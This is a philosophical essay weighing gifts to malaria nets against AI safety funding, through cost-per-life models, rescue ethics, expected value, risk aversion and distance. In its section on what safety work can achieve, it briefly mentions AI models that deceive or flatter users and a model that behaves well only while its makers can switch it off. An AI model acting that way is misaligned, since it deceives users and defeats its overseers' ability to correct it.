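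On the other hand, AI could reduce what the nets achieve. A two-year-old saved by a net this year gains little if an AI kills everyone two years later. If AI instead makes the world very rich, poor countries may soon no longer need donated nets. Coefficient Giving mentions this second possibility as one reason to spend its aid budget faster. None of this makes the calculation much less useful, because the figure for AI safety is uncertain by far more than a factor of two.

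### Estimates of the risk

A donor judging whether $1 billion could reduce the risk by 0.0024 points might start with the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was over 10 percent.

Other groups gave very different answers. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) describes a forecasting tournament in which people with strong records of predicting world events put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Experts in the relevant fields put it at 3 percent. Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 25 percent. The questions differ, since a catastrophe need not kill everyone. All the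 answers date from 2022 or 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that the same people might answer differently now.

A $1 billion gift breaks even if it removes about one part in 2,000 of a 5 percent risk of extinction, or one part in 156 of a 0.38 percent risk. Estimates of the risk don't show whether money can reduce it by that much.

The evidence for asteroid defence is better than the evidence for AI safety. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that NASA deliberately changed a harmless asteroid's path in 2022, and guesses that about $3 billion of American spending has permanently halved the risk of a devastating strike on the United States. The estimate is rough, but someone could check each part of it. For AI, there is no record of past catastrophes to count, and no defence has passed a comparable test.

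### Models with a missing number

Economists have nevertheless built models of how much to spend on AI safety. Jones divides the risk into a part that money can remove and a part that it can't. In the baseline version, the total risk is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. If *y* is the amount spent, in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

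0.5% + 0.5% × (½)<sup>*y*</sup>.

Jones assumed a value for the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and also tried values from 0 to 0.99. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the best amount to spend was nothing in about a third of 10 million simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending did too little.

In Jones's baseline version, with an American GDP of $31 trillion, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about one in nine million. If that protects everyone on Earth, it saves about 900 lives in expectation, at $1.1 million each. That is well below the roughly $10 million American agencies will pay to save a life, but more than 200 times the cost of saving one through aid. Even with the most favourable values Jones tried, saving a life costs about $41,000.

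So Jones can be right that the United States should spend far more on AI safety, and the country could likewise be right to fund the $400 billion package of measures against AI, pandemics and nuclear war, while a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should still buy bed nets. If the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves an expected five million lives at $80,000 each.

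Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even larger figure for what society should pay. They calculate that an impartial planner facing a risk of only 1 percent would give up at least a tenth of the world's consumption every year to avoid it. Because they compare a world with the risk to a world without it, their figure measures what safety would be worth if money could buy it. It doesn't estimate how much safety a donor would get for $1 billion.

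A post by Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a different rule, in which each doubling of all the safety research done so far removes 5 percent of the existing risk. A reader later found errors in the post's sources, including a forecast that does not exist, and Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration. Hazem says that nobody has measured the effect of a doubling. Depending on what one assumes about that effect, the whole field might be lowering the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3.

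If the risk of everyone dying is 5 percent and a doubling costs $10 billion, each $1 billion would lower the risk by an average of 0.025 percentage points, ten times the reduction needed to match aid. The table compares this result with the others, counting only people now alive.

| Assumption | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | $1.1 million |
| $400 billion package lowers the risk by 0.1 points | $80,000 |
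| Jones, most favourable values | $41,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 points | $12,000 |
| Hazem's rule, with a 5 percent risk and $10 billion per doubling | $490 |
| Aid | $3,500 to $5,500 |

The highest and lowest figures for AI safety differ more than two-thousandfold. Jones starts from a risk of 1 percent instead of 5, but that explains only a factor of five. The rest comes from different guesses about what the money achieves. Averaging the figures would be a mistake, because none of them is a measurement. AI safety could be a much better buy than nets or a much worse one, and neither conclusion requires an obvious error.

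### What safety work can achieve

Recent research gives some reason to think safety work can succeed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery of users. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

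It doesn't give the probability of averting a catastrophe, though. Nobody knows how often faults like these would lead to mass deaths, or whether the same methods would work on far more capable systems. The faults most likely to kill people may also be ones that no one can yet measure, such as a model behaving well only while its makers can switch it off.

Another way to reduce the risk is to delay dangerous AI capabilities. Suppose an AI company puts off training its next model, and this delays those capabilities by two and a half days.

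Even such a short delay might be valuable. If an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of everyone's death by one percentage point, two and a half days would lower it by 0.007 points, nearly three times what $1 billion has to achieve. If people wasted the extra time, the delay would save no one. So a donor who knew the length of the delay would still have to estimate how much each day would lower the risk. It is also unclear what a donor could pay for that would make a company wait.

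A conservation charity can measure some of its results by counting birds, but AI safety funders can't tell from the absence of a catastrophe which grants worked, so they have to rely on indirect signs of progress. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff point out that which signs funders trust depends on what they already believe about AI.

### Gifts that do harm

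All these calculations assume that safety spending lowers the risk at least slightly, but some of it may raise the risk. The best-known dispute concerns $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave to OpenAI, which now makes some of the world's most capable AI systems. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI grow and so sped up a dangerous technology. According to Campos and Schiff, defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, while the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. But if OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, the grant paid for almost no additional research, and the case for it depends entirely on the influence.

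Ordinary research can have the same problem. In a comment on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argues that much past safety work made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Dickens advises against starting a career in the field without a theory of how earlier work did harm and a plan to avoid repeating it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first institutes to study AI risk, goes further and says the whole difficulty is making sure one's effect is positive. Yudkowsky thinks even useless work does harm, because it takes up attention.

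Another commenter cites the default settings of a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which a small project on AI misalignment has a 96.4 percent chance of making no difference. If it does make a difference, it has a 70 percent chance of doing good. If good and bad effects were equally large, the bad ones would cancel about 43 percent of the expected benefit. That would make AI safety less effective without ruling it out. But the 70 percent is another guess, and if the true figure were below 50 percent, the expected effect would be harmful.

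Aid can also do harm, for instance by spreading drug resistance. But doctors can test for resistant parasites and change the medicine, whereas a donor who has accidentally sped up AI development may never find out.

### What a small donor adds

Recent growth in funding for AI safety has made it harder to argue that the field is so short of money that even a small gift would fund something important. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. One grant, to a new alignment research organisation, was for $160 million. A $1,000 gift is less than a millionth of what this one funder expects to commit in 2026.

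Far more money may follow as the wealth created by AI reaches philanthropists. A recruitment post from May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. According to the post, the field lacks people who can find good projects. Coefficient Giving warns, however, that much of the new money it expects depends on the price of some extremely volatile assets and may never arrive.

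One commenter on the recruitment post was puzzled, and named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. The reply gave several reasons why good groups still lack money, and a small gift does different things in each case:

- Some groups want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Only other donors can help with that, so here a small gift adds the most.
- Some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. A gift still adds something, though less than the field's best projects would suggest.
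- Some are waiting because the staff haven't had time to look at them. A gift brings the work forward by a few months, but if Coefficient Giving later gives that much less, the donor has mostly saved a large funder some money.

A small donor would need to know which case applies, but little public information is available. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this is because the biggest funders have little incentive to publish their evaluations and because criticising colleagues in a small field is uncomfortable. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) published an old study of how to set a standard for such grants and remarked that the work would no longer seem worth the effort, given how funders behave.

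Big funders are also giving more to aid. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. But more than four million young children still die each year in poorer countries, and GiveWell says the needs far exceed the money it expects to raise. Small gifts also expand health programmes more easily, since another $6 buys another net but can't buy a few more minutes of a good grantmaker's time. A donor with a few hundred dollars and no inside knowledge is therefore more likely to make a difference by giving to aid.

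### Money and careers

If AI safety is short of people more than money, the most useful thing someone can give may be their work. According to the recruitment post, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving is predicted to direct more than $30 million in their first year. Few people could donate that much. But the grantmaker's contribution is only the difference between what the money does in their hands and what it would have done otherwise. According to the post, when the organisation hires one person fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

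That difference depends on who else would have taken the job. Hazem guesses that a new safety researcher adds only 30 percent of what they produce, because someone else would often have done similar work, but found no data on this. A gift raises the same issue when another funder would have paid. The issue is more personal with a career, because someone can spend ten years doing a job that the next applicant would have done equally well.

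Few people have the option of working in AI safety anyway. The recruitment post describes some of its grantmaking jobs as suitable for new graduates, but a commenter pointed out that the graduates it mentioned had all been to Harvard or Oxford. Another complained that organisations beg for applicants and then turn away thousands of clever people. A duty to work in AI safety could apply only to those who have a real chance of being useful there.

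Careers can also do a great deal in aid. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Dr Nalin, a physiologist who helped to develop oral rehydration therapy, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea. Partly because of such work, diarrhoea now kills about three million fewer people a year than it did 50 years ago. When that research began, nobody could have reliably estimated its cost per life saved. The lack of a reliable estimate for AI safety research today therefore doesn't prove that the research will fail, though it is a reason to be cautious about telling people that they must pay for it.

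Choosing a career in AI safety also requires a different kind of sacrifice than giving money does. Someone who gives $5,000 gives up a holiday or some savings and otherwise lives as before. A computer science student who would enjoy safety research as much as any other job may sacrifice even less by choosing it. A 45-year-old nurse with two children would have to retrain for years on a lower income for a job they might never get.

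## Whether a tiny chance of saving many people counts as a rescue

Someone who buys mosquito nets never learns which child would have died without them, while someone who funds AI safety has a tiny chance of helping to save everybody but will almost certainly save nobody. Pummer uses four cases to separate these two kinds of uncertainty in chapter 5 of *The Rules of Rescue*.

| Case | What the helper can do | Expected lives saved | Chance of saving nobody |
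|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Save one particular person, with a 99 percent chance of success | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Closed diffusion | Save one person out of 300, without knowing which | About 1 | Close to zero |
| Open diffusion | Give each of 3,000 people an independent 1-in-300 chance of rescue | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| Risky diffusion | Take a 1-in-300 chance of saving all 300 people | 1 | 299 in 300 |

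In all three diffusion cases, each person gains about the same 1-in-300 chance of survival. But in open diffusion, 3,000 people each have an independent chance, so a few of them will almost certainly survive, whereas in risky diffusion either all 300 people survive or none do.

Pummer thinks it hardly matters that the helper can't tell in advance whom they will save. He is more hesitant about risky diffusion, where he thinks the helper still has a strong reason to act but morality may require a smaller sacrifice. He also thinks a helper is permitted to save one person for sure instead of taking a 1-in-300 chance of saving 600, even though the gamble saves two people in expectation.

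That permission is hard to explain, because Pummer also holds that people must normally save two strangers rather than one. If a requiring reason weakened only in proportion to the chance of success, a 1-in-300 chance of saving 600 people would count for as much as saving two for sure, and the helper would have to take that chance rather than save one person for sure. So either the reason weakens faster than the chance of success falls, or certainty matters in itself.

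### Where nets and AI safety fit

A gift of nets is mostly open diffusion. In GiveWell's example from Guinea, $4,500 buys nets for 1,431 people and saves about one life, so each person gains roughly a 1-in-1,400 chance of being saved. A gift ten times as large should save about ten people and, if the deaths are independent, has about a 1-in-22,000 chance of saving nobody, as in Pummer's case.

The match isn't perfect, because some doubts about nets apply to the whole gift at once. Another funder might have bought the same nets, or the local mosquitoes might resist the insecticide. If there is a one-in-ten chance of such a problem, the gift has at least a one-in-ten chance of saving nobody, however many nets it buys.

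A single small gift is also unlikely to save anyone, but someone who gives $45 a month for forty years gives a total of $21,600, which has about a 99 percent chance of saving at least one person.

An AI safety gift is much closer to risky diffusion. By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, giving $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe. The gift can make no difference either because the catastrophe happens anyway or because it was never going to happen. In the second case, the gift is like a smoke alarm in a house that never catches fire. People still have good reason to install smoke alarms, so the size of the chance matters more than the possibility that nobody will need saving.

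### Ten billion small claims

In a review of *The Rules of Rescue*, Muñoz objects that Pummer's discussion of risk consists mostly of intuitions that opponents have principled reasons to reject. Muñoz compares a 99 percent chance of saving one man, Alan, with a 99 percent chance of saving two people whom a lottery will pick from ten billion. Pummer would favour the second option, since it will almost certainly save more people.

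Some philosophers instead assess a choice *ex ante*, by what each person stands to gain at the time of the choice. Alan gains a 99 percent chance of survival, while each of the ten billion gains about one chance in five billion. Many philosophers also accept limited aggregation, the view that claims can add up only if they are similar enough in size. No number of headaches, for example, could outweigh a death. Together, these two views imply that one should save Alan.

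This objection applies to aid as well as AI safety. A gift of nets gives no child a large chance of rescue, so a donor who held both views would have to favour a charity that concentrates its help on people it can identify. Pummer could avoid this conclusion by rejecting *ex ante* assessment, but Muñoz complains that the book gives no argument for doing so.

In a variation on Muñoz's lottery, someone can either save one person's legs or stop a machine that will kill a thousand people at random out of ten billion. Nobody's risk of death is more than one in ten million, so each person at risk has only a trivial claim compared with the person who would lose both legs. Someone who combines *ex ante* assessment with limited aggregation would therefore save the legs even though a thousand people will certainly die as a result, which is very hard to accept.

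Muñoz suspects that Pummer favours an *ex post* view, based on the claims people will predictably have once everyone knows the outcome. In the machine case, a thousand people will each have a claim with a life at stake. The view also fits Pummer's four cases. In closed and open diffusion, someone will almost certainly die if the helper does nothing and live if the helper acts. In risky diffusion, there is probably no such person. The *ex post* view therefore supports a duty to buy nets more clearly than a duty to fund AI safety, though its defenders still have to decide how much a small chance of many such claims should count.

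### When gambles add up

Pummer grants that many separate gambles can together resemble open diffusion. Suppose 30,000 helpers each choose between saving one person for sure and taking a 1-in-300 chance of saving a different group of 600. If they all choose the sure rescue, they save 30,000 people. If they all gamble, about 100 of them will succeed and save about 60,000 people, and the chance that they will save fewer than 30,000 is less than one in a million. So if everyone uses Pummer's permission to choose the sure rescue, about 30,000 more people die than if everyone gambles.

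Gifts to AI safety aren't separate gambles in this sense, since they all bear on the same catastrophe, but their chances of success can still add up. Suppose 300 donors can each add a 1-in-300 chance of saving the same 600 people, and none of these chances overlap. If they all give, the 600 will certainly live. If they spend the money on sure rescues instead, they will save only 300.

But if AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, even removing the whole risk would make a difference in only one case out of 20. All the donors, companies and governments together would therefore still face risky diffusion, though rescuers often accept such odds. A coastguard would search for a missing crew even if the chance of finding them alive were only one in 20.

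A single donor is more like someone who pays for a spoonful of the helicopter's fuel. The search may well be a rescue, but it doesn't follow that paying for the fuel is one, or that this person must pay. Giving $10,000 doesn't make other people give, so the donor still reduces the chance of catastrophe by about one in ten billion. A funder with $1 billion is in a different position, because at the same rate its money has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe.

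Judging donors as a group makes sense for deciding what they should do together, but it doesn't establish what any one of them must do when the others haven't agreed to a plan. The drawback of judging each donor alone is that each can correctly say their gift will almost certainly change nothing, even when all the gifts together would noticeably lower the risk.

### The case for expected value

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's *Expected Utility Maximization* describes maximising expected value as the standard way to choose under uncertainty. If value is measured in lives saved, a 1-in-300 chance of saving 600 people is better than saving one person for sure.

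One argument for this rule starts with saving one person for certain. It seems better to take a 99 percent chance of saving two people, then a 98 percent chance of saving four, and so on. Each step lowers the chance by about a hundredth of its value and doubles the number of people. After about 2,300 steps, the chance is one in ten billion and the number of lives is astronomical. Anyone who still prefers to save one person for certain has to reject at least one step, and so hold that a slight drop in the chance outweighs doubling the number of lives.

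In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao instead considers long series of decisions and argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want every decision in the series to maximize expected value, because good and bad luck tend to even out. This argument works well for the 30,000 helpers but much less well at odds of one in ten billion. Even if all 8.2 billion people alive each took one separate gamble at those odds, the chance that any of them succeeded would be only about 56 percent.

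The main problem with expected value is fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs any ordinary good. In a case called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to save 10<sup>20</sup> lives by magic in return. If the promise has one chance in 10<sup>15</sup> of being true, handing over the wallet saves 100,000 lives in expectation. Almost nobody thinks that handing it over is required, or even sensible.

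### Risk aversion about one's gift or about the world

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which people may reasonably give extra weight to the worse possible results. With two possible outcomes, a worse one worth *u*<sub>1</sub> and a better one worth *u*<sub>2</sub>, the value of a gamble is

*u*<sub>1</sub> + *r*(*p*) × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>),

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) equals *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *p* squared, so that a chance of 0.8 counts as 0.64 and a chance of 0.4 as only 0.16.

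The squaring rule fits Pummer's judgments when applied to the number of people a helper saves. Open diffusion keeps most of its value, counting as about 8.2 lives instead of ten. A 1-in-300 chance of saving 600 people counts as only 1/150 of a life, so saving one person for sure counts 150 times as much.

The result changes completely if the donor is cautious about how things go for the world. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, and that the world's value is −100 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A gift to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4 percent. A gift to aid raises the world's value by about 1.05 if there is no catastrophe. Each gift adds 1 to the expected value. Under the squaring rule, the world is valued at −9.75 with neither gift, −8.80 with the aid gift, and −7.84 with the safety gift. Someone who is cautious on the world's behalf therefore values the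 safety gift about twice as much as the aid gift.

Hilary Greaves draws the same distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She says that people who want to be certain of making a difference should avoid work on extinction, since their contribution has only a tiny chance of changing the outcome. But wanting that certainty, she says, isn't what people normally mean by risk aversion.

Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that being risk-averse about the difference one makes conflicts with benevolence. In an invented example, two miners are stuck underground, and another crew is equally likely to save one of them or neither. A helper can use either a drill, which will save one more miner whether or not the crew succeeds, or a pump, which will save both if the crew fails but no one else if it succeeds.

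With either tool, there is an even chance that one miner lives and an even chance that both do. A helper who is cautious about the difference they make prefers the drill, because it guarantees them a rescue. They would still prefer the drill if the pump also spared a miner a broken finger, which would make the overall prospects with the pump slightly better. Decision theorists call this a violation of stochastic dominance. Greaves and colleagues add that such preferences lead to collective defeat, in which people who each act on them bring about a worse result as a group. The 30,000 helpers who all choose the sure rescue are an example.

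Caution about the world avoids this problem but can favor extinction over survival. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, and a long future has a 60 percent chance of being worth 100 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −100. The long future has an expected value of 20, so survival is better. The squaring rule lowers that value to −28, so a cautious person would prefer extinction and might even have reason to hasten it.

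Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects any risk aversion in choices that affect other people's welfare. People may be as cautious as they like with their own lives, but a donor's discomfort with risk is a poor reason to save fewer strangers. This seems right about a donor who wants the satisfaction of success, but less clearly right about one who gives the worst results extra weight for the sake of the people who would suffer them.

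Some donors dislike not knowing the odds more than they dislike bad odds. One rule for them is to calculate the expected value on the lowest and highest credible estimates, then take a weighted average. Current guesses about what $1 billion achieves for AI safety run from about 900 lives saved to two million, counting only people now alive. If a donor gives the highest guess a weight of a quarter, the average for AI safety is about 500,000 lives, compared with 200,000 for aid. Aid does better if the weight is below about a tenth. That threshold is higher if the lowest estimate allows for the possibility that funding AI safety does harm.

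### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility*, defends treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This is called Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recounts that he proposed it in 1714 to solve the St. Petersburg paradox, which involves a game where someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Ignoring very long runs of tails makes the game worth a modest sum. The same rule would let people refuse to give Pascal's mugger their money.

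If people may ignore chances below one in a million, a donor could also ignore the effect of a $10,000 gift to AI safety. But the same threshold would excuse people from wearing seat belts. Suppose leaving the belt off adds a one-in-ten-million risk of death to each trip. A driver who ignored that risk every time would never wear a belt, and over 50,000 trips would face an extra risk of death of about one in 200.

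It is also hard to decide what counts as a single outcome. Suppose a closed diffusion case involves ten million people instead of 300, so that each person has a one in ten million chance of being the one who lives. Someone who ignored every outcome that unlikely would ignore a rescue that is certain to save somebody. The natural fix is to treat "one person lives" as a single outcome, but discounters then need a general rule for grouping outcomes. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any such rule has serious problems, and that some rules lead to the fanatical conclusions that discounting was supposed to prevent.

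Petra Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that discounting tiny probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, partly because of collective action. If a million donors each ignore their own tiny effect, none of them gives, and together they pass up a chance that none of them would have ignored. Suppose a million gifts of $10,000 would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the threshold of one in a million, so a discounter who considers the donors' combined effect has to count it.

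This also separates AI safety from Pascal's mugging. A million people handing over their wallets would not make the mugger's promise more believable, but a million donations to AI safety might pay for research that lowers the risk.

The difficulty is deciding whether the relevant group is everyone who funds AI safety, everyone who could afford to, or everyone who takes long shots for good causes. If the group is large enough, its combined chance of success will exceed the threshold for almost any real risk, and then discounting small chances excuses hardly anyone. People who care only about the results of their own choices also can't simply count the group's chance of success, because they don't control what other donors do and that chance isn't the one they add by giving. To count it, they need a further reason to do their part in what the group could achieve.

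### Choosing a cause after deciding to give

Someone who doesn't have to give but has decided to might still have to give where their money does the most good. Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, defend this conditional duty by comparing giving to rescue. It is wrong to sacrifice an arm to save one stranger when the same sacrifice would save five.

The comparison leads to a puzzle discovered by Joe Horton and set out in *All or nothing, but if not all, next best or nothing*. Someone can do nothing, sacrifice both arms to save one child, or make the same sacrifice to save two children. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong. It seems to follow that someone who won't save both ought to save neither, which would be absurd.

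Pummer's solution is a conditional permission. Saving only one person is wrong, but someone who isn't going to save both may save one or do nothing. Likewise, a donor who refuses to support the best charity may support the next best, and critics shouldn't tell them that keeping their money would be better.

The duty is easy to apply to two similar health programmes. At GiveWell's average prices, $38,500 saves seven lives through malaria nets or 11 through vitamin A supplements. Both gifts resemble open diffusion. If the donor has no reason to doubt the figures, no special tie to either programme and no other reason to prefer nets, Horton and Pummer would expect the donor to choose the supplements.

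Whether the duty extends to AI safety depends on how it is stated. Under a principle called Costless Good, it is wrong to bear a cost for some good when the same cost would promote a greater good. If the good is measured in expected lives saved, a donor must choose AI safety whenever it saves more of them. A less controversial principle, Costless Aid, is based on people's claims to help. Someone has a claim if they are badly off enough and the donor can benefit them enough, and the donor must satisfy the weightier set of claims. A donor can accept this and still doubt that a one-in-ten-billion improvement in someone's prospects is enough of a benefit. On the usual view, people who will never exist have no claims, so the largest numbers in the case for AI safety don't count under Costless Aid.

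Pummer's own view of risky diffusion supports the same conclusion. If a helper may save one person for sure instead of taking a 1-in-300 chance of saving 600, a donor may presumably choose a large gift of nets over an AI safety gift that saves twice as many lives in expectation. It is unclear how far this permission goes, but it is harder to defend if the gamble would save a thousand times as many lives in expectation. A donor with only $45 also can't appeal to certainty, since their gift of nets will probably save nobody either.

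Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects to the comparison itself. According to Sinclair, arguments like Horton and Pummer's make doing the most good the default, which people may depart from mainly because of the sacrifice it would require. A more thorough non-consequentialist rejects that default. On such a view, someone whose sister died of malaria wouldn't need a special excuse to buy bed nets instead of funding AI safety. The case of the two children still shows that there are limits on how people may help, but in that case the helper lets a second child die for no reason.

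A donor who is unsure might want to split the money. Suppose each $100 does either one or two units of good, with even odds, at each of two unrelated charities. Giving $200 to one of them produces either two units or four. Splitting it produces three units half the time and makes both extremes less likely. The average is three either way, so only a cautious donor has a reason to split. But a donor who is cautious about the total good done, and not just the good their own gift does, should also consider what everyone else gives. When most other donors support nets, the better hedge may be to put the whole gift into AI safety.

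The conditional duty is easier to defend when the choice is between two AI safety projects. If each has a small chance of saving the same people from the same catastrophe, at equal cost, but one is twice as likely to succeed, neither offers a sure rescue that could justify choosing the weaker project. A donor who knows this and has no other reason to prefer the weaker project should fund the stronger one, even if they had no duty to give to AI safety at all.

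## Whether distance in space or time weakens the duty

Singer thought it made no moral difference whether someone in need was ten yards or ten thousand miles away. If he was wrong, people might owe much less to distant strangers with malaria than to a child in a nearby pond. The implications for AI safety are less obvious, since an AI catastrophe could kill a donor's neighbours as well as people on other continents and people not yet born.

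### Near and far strangers

The philosopher Frances Kamm uses two examples to argue that distance can matter. In Near Alone, someone visiting a foreign country sees many children drowning in a nearby pond. Nobody else can help, and the visitor can save one child by putting $500 into a machine that works the rescue equipment. In Far Alone, the visitor knows that children are drowning in a distant part of the same country, and putting $500 into the machine would again be certain to save one. Kamm judges that the duty to pay is stronger in Near Alone, although the cost, the chance of success and the number of helpers are the same.

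Kamm explains the difference by people's own perspective. According to the summary on the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* page, what is close "looms larger" to people than what is far away. On Kamm's account, morality allows people to act from this perspective, and those who do so acquire strong duties to help whoever is near. The idea that people who may put their own lives first must also look after what is around them has some appeal. But how large someone looms doesn't depend very closely on physical distance, since a sister in Australia looms larger than a stranger on the next railway platform.

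Kamm (2004), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, argues that philosophers have framed the question too narrowly by asking only how far the helper is from the victim. The helper may also be near the threat, as when a runaway barge drifts past someone's house towards a distant town. Or the victim may be near equipment the helper controls, as when a swimmer is drowning beside a boat whose owner is abroad but can steer it by remote control. According to a review of *Intricate Ethics*, in which Kamm develops these ideas, Kamm thinks that anyone who denies that distance matters must reject a range of common intuitions that people have more responsibility for threats near them, and for victims near equipment they control.

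Control over a threat seems to explain the duty to stop it better than distance does. Suppose one engineer is standing beside the computers that run a dangerous AI and another is overseas, but each could cut the power just as reliably. If nearness counted, the engineer overseas would have a weaker duty to stop the AI, which is hard to believe.

### Conspicuous needs

Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) offers a rival explanation of why distant needs seem less pressing. In the Vintage Sedan, a driver meets a man who has badly wounded his leg on barbed wire while trespassing. Taking him to hospital would save the leg, but his blood would do over $5,000 of damage to the car's leather seats. The driver leaves him there, and he loses the leg. In the Envelope, someone throws away an appeal from UNICEF, knowing that a $100 gift would have saved more than thirty children.

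Most people condemn the driver and excuse the person with the envelope. Yet helping would have cost the driver over fifty times as much, and the only victim lost a leg rather than his life and was largely to blame for his injury. The price in the Envelope is far too low, since by today's estimates $100 covers about a fortieth of the cost of saving a child's life. But the puzzle remains, because the money for the car seats would still save about one child.

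Unger answers that the wounded man's need is conspicuous and the children's need is not. A need can be close or in plain sight without being conspicuous. Passers-by can clearly see a shabby person lying on a gloomy New York street, yet that person's needs hardly hold their attention. Nobody would conclude that passers-by owe the person less because they are used to the sight. Unger thinks conspicuousness has little moral weight but distorts judgments about charity in the same way.

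This is a good explanation of the reaction, but it doesn't prove the reaction mistaken. People might both notice near victims more easily and owe them more. To separate the two, suppose the wounded man had called the driver by radio from ten miles away. Refusing to fetch him would still seem terrible, which suggests that ten miles, at least, makes little difference. In *Rescue and Harm* (1999), a reply to Unger, Kamm asks, among other things, whether distance from strangers alters what people must sacrifice for them.

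### Woollard on personal involvement

Fiona Woollard reaches a view close to Kamm's through an argument about ownership. In *On doing and allowing harm*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Woollard argues that under a duty to help, other people's needs determine how the helper's body and belongings are used. If such duties were demanding and frequent, people would not really own anything, even their own bodies. So morality can require large sacrifices only in rare cases, and there must be a test for identifying them.

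Woollard asks whether the helper is personally involved in an emergency. People are involved if they are physically close, if they are the only ones who can help, or if they have had a personal encounter with the victim. On this view, someone at Singer's pond must rescue the drowning child even if they will miss a meeting worth £10,000 or almost certainly break both legs in the process. Woollard doubts that they would have to break their own legs first if the rescue required it, and does not think they must give up their life.

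Donors to distant charities usually fail this test, so they need not make sacrifices on that scale. But Woollard thinks people can still owe smaller, regular contributions to continuing needs, and that most people in wealthy countries fall far short of what they owe to the global poor. A history of oppression and exploitation has also weakened the claim that people in wealthy countries have to what they own. The argument about ownership doesn't limit the smaller contributions to poverty, so some could go to AI safety.

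Pummer and Crisp (2019), in *Rescue and personal involvement*, reply that Woollard's cases differ in too many ways. They argue that in more carefully matched cases, being close to the victim, being the only helper and meeting the victim are each intuitively insufficient to create a duty to make a large sacrifice. If they are right, Woollard could still hold that large demands must be rare, but would need another way to decide when they arise.

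### Varying distance alone

Kamm's own pair has a flaw of this kind, because the visitor sees the children in Near Alone but only knows about them in Far Alone. Pummer removes that difference with two cases in which a boulder is about to kill a stranger, whom the helper can save at some personal sacrifice. The stranger is 10 feet away in one case and 1,000 miles away in the other, but in both the stranger is behind a wall and the helper sees them only on a phone. Pummer finds that the duty to help seems equally strong in the two cases, and concludes that distance does not matter in itself.

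That judgment seems right, and it casts doubt on distance as an excuse. A donor who wants to treat a child in Malawi differently from a child in the pond needs another reason, such as the number of other possible helpers or the likelihood that the gift will work.

But the comparison involves only one emergency and one helper, so even if the two duties in it are equally strict, it doesn't follow that giving to charity is as strict a duty as pulling a child from a pond. A defender of Kamm might also say that the wall and the phone remove whatever normally makes nearness matter. Pummer can answer that this other factor then matters, rather than distance itself. The method also relies on intuitions, so it gives people who react differently little reason to agree. In a review of *The Rules of Rescue*, Igneski makes this complaint about the book's explanations in general, but accepts that the examples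 help to isolate the relevant factors.

Kamm has a more interesting reply, about whether people have to know of the needs at all. She thinks someone who could see across continents would be allowed to switch off their awareness of distant needs, but not to switch off their awareness of near ones to avoid having to help. If so, distance affects which needs people may avoid knowing about, even if their duty to help is just as strict in a distant emergency they do know about.

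The permission to switch off long-distance sight is plausible, but perhaps because of how many emergencies it would reveal rather than how far away they are. Someone who could see across continents would see thousands of people dying every day, and nobody could live with that in view, whereas few people ever come across a drowning child on a walk. To test whether distance itself explains the permission, suppose the long sight showed just one emergency in a lifetime. Switching it off as the boulder began to roll would seem no better at 1,000 miles than at ten feet.

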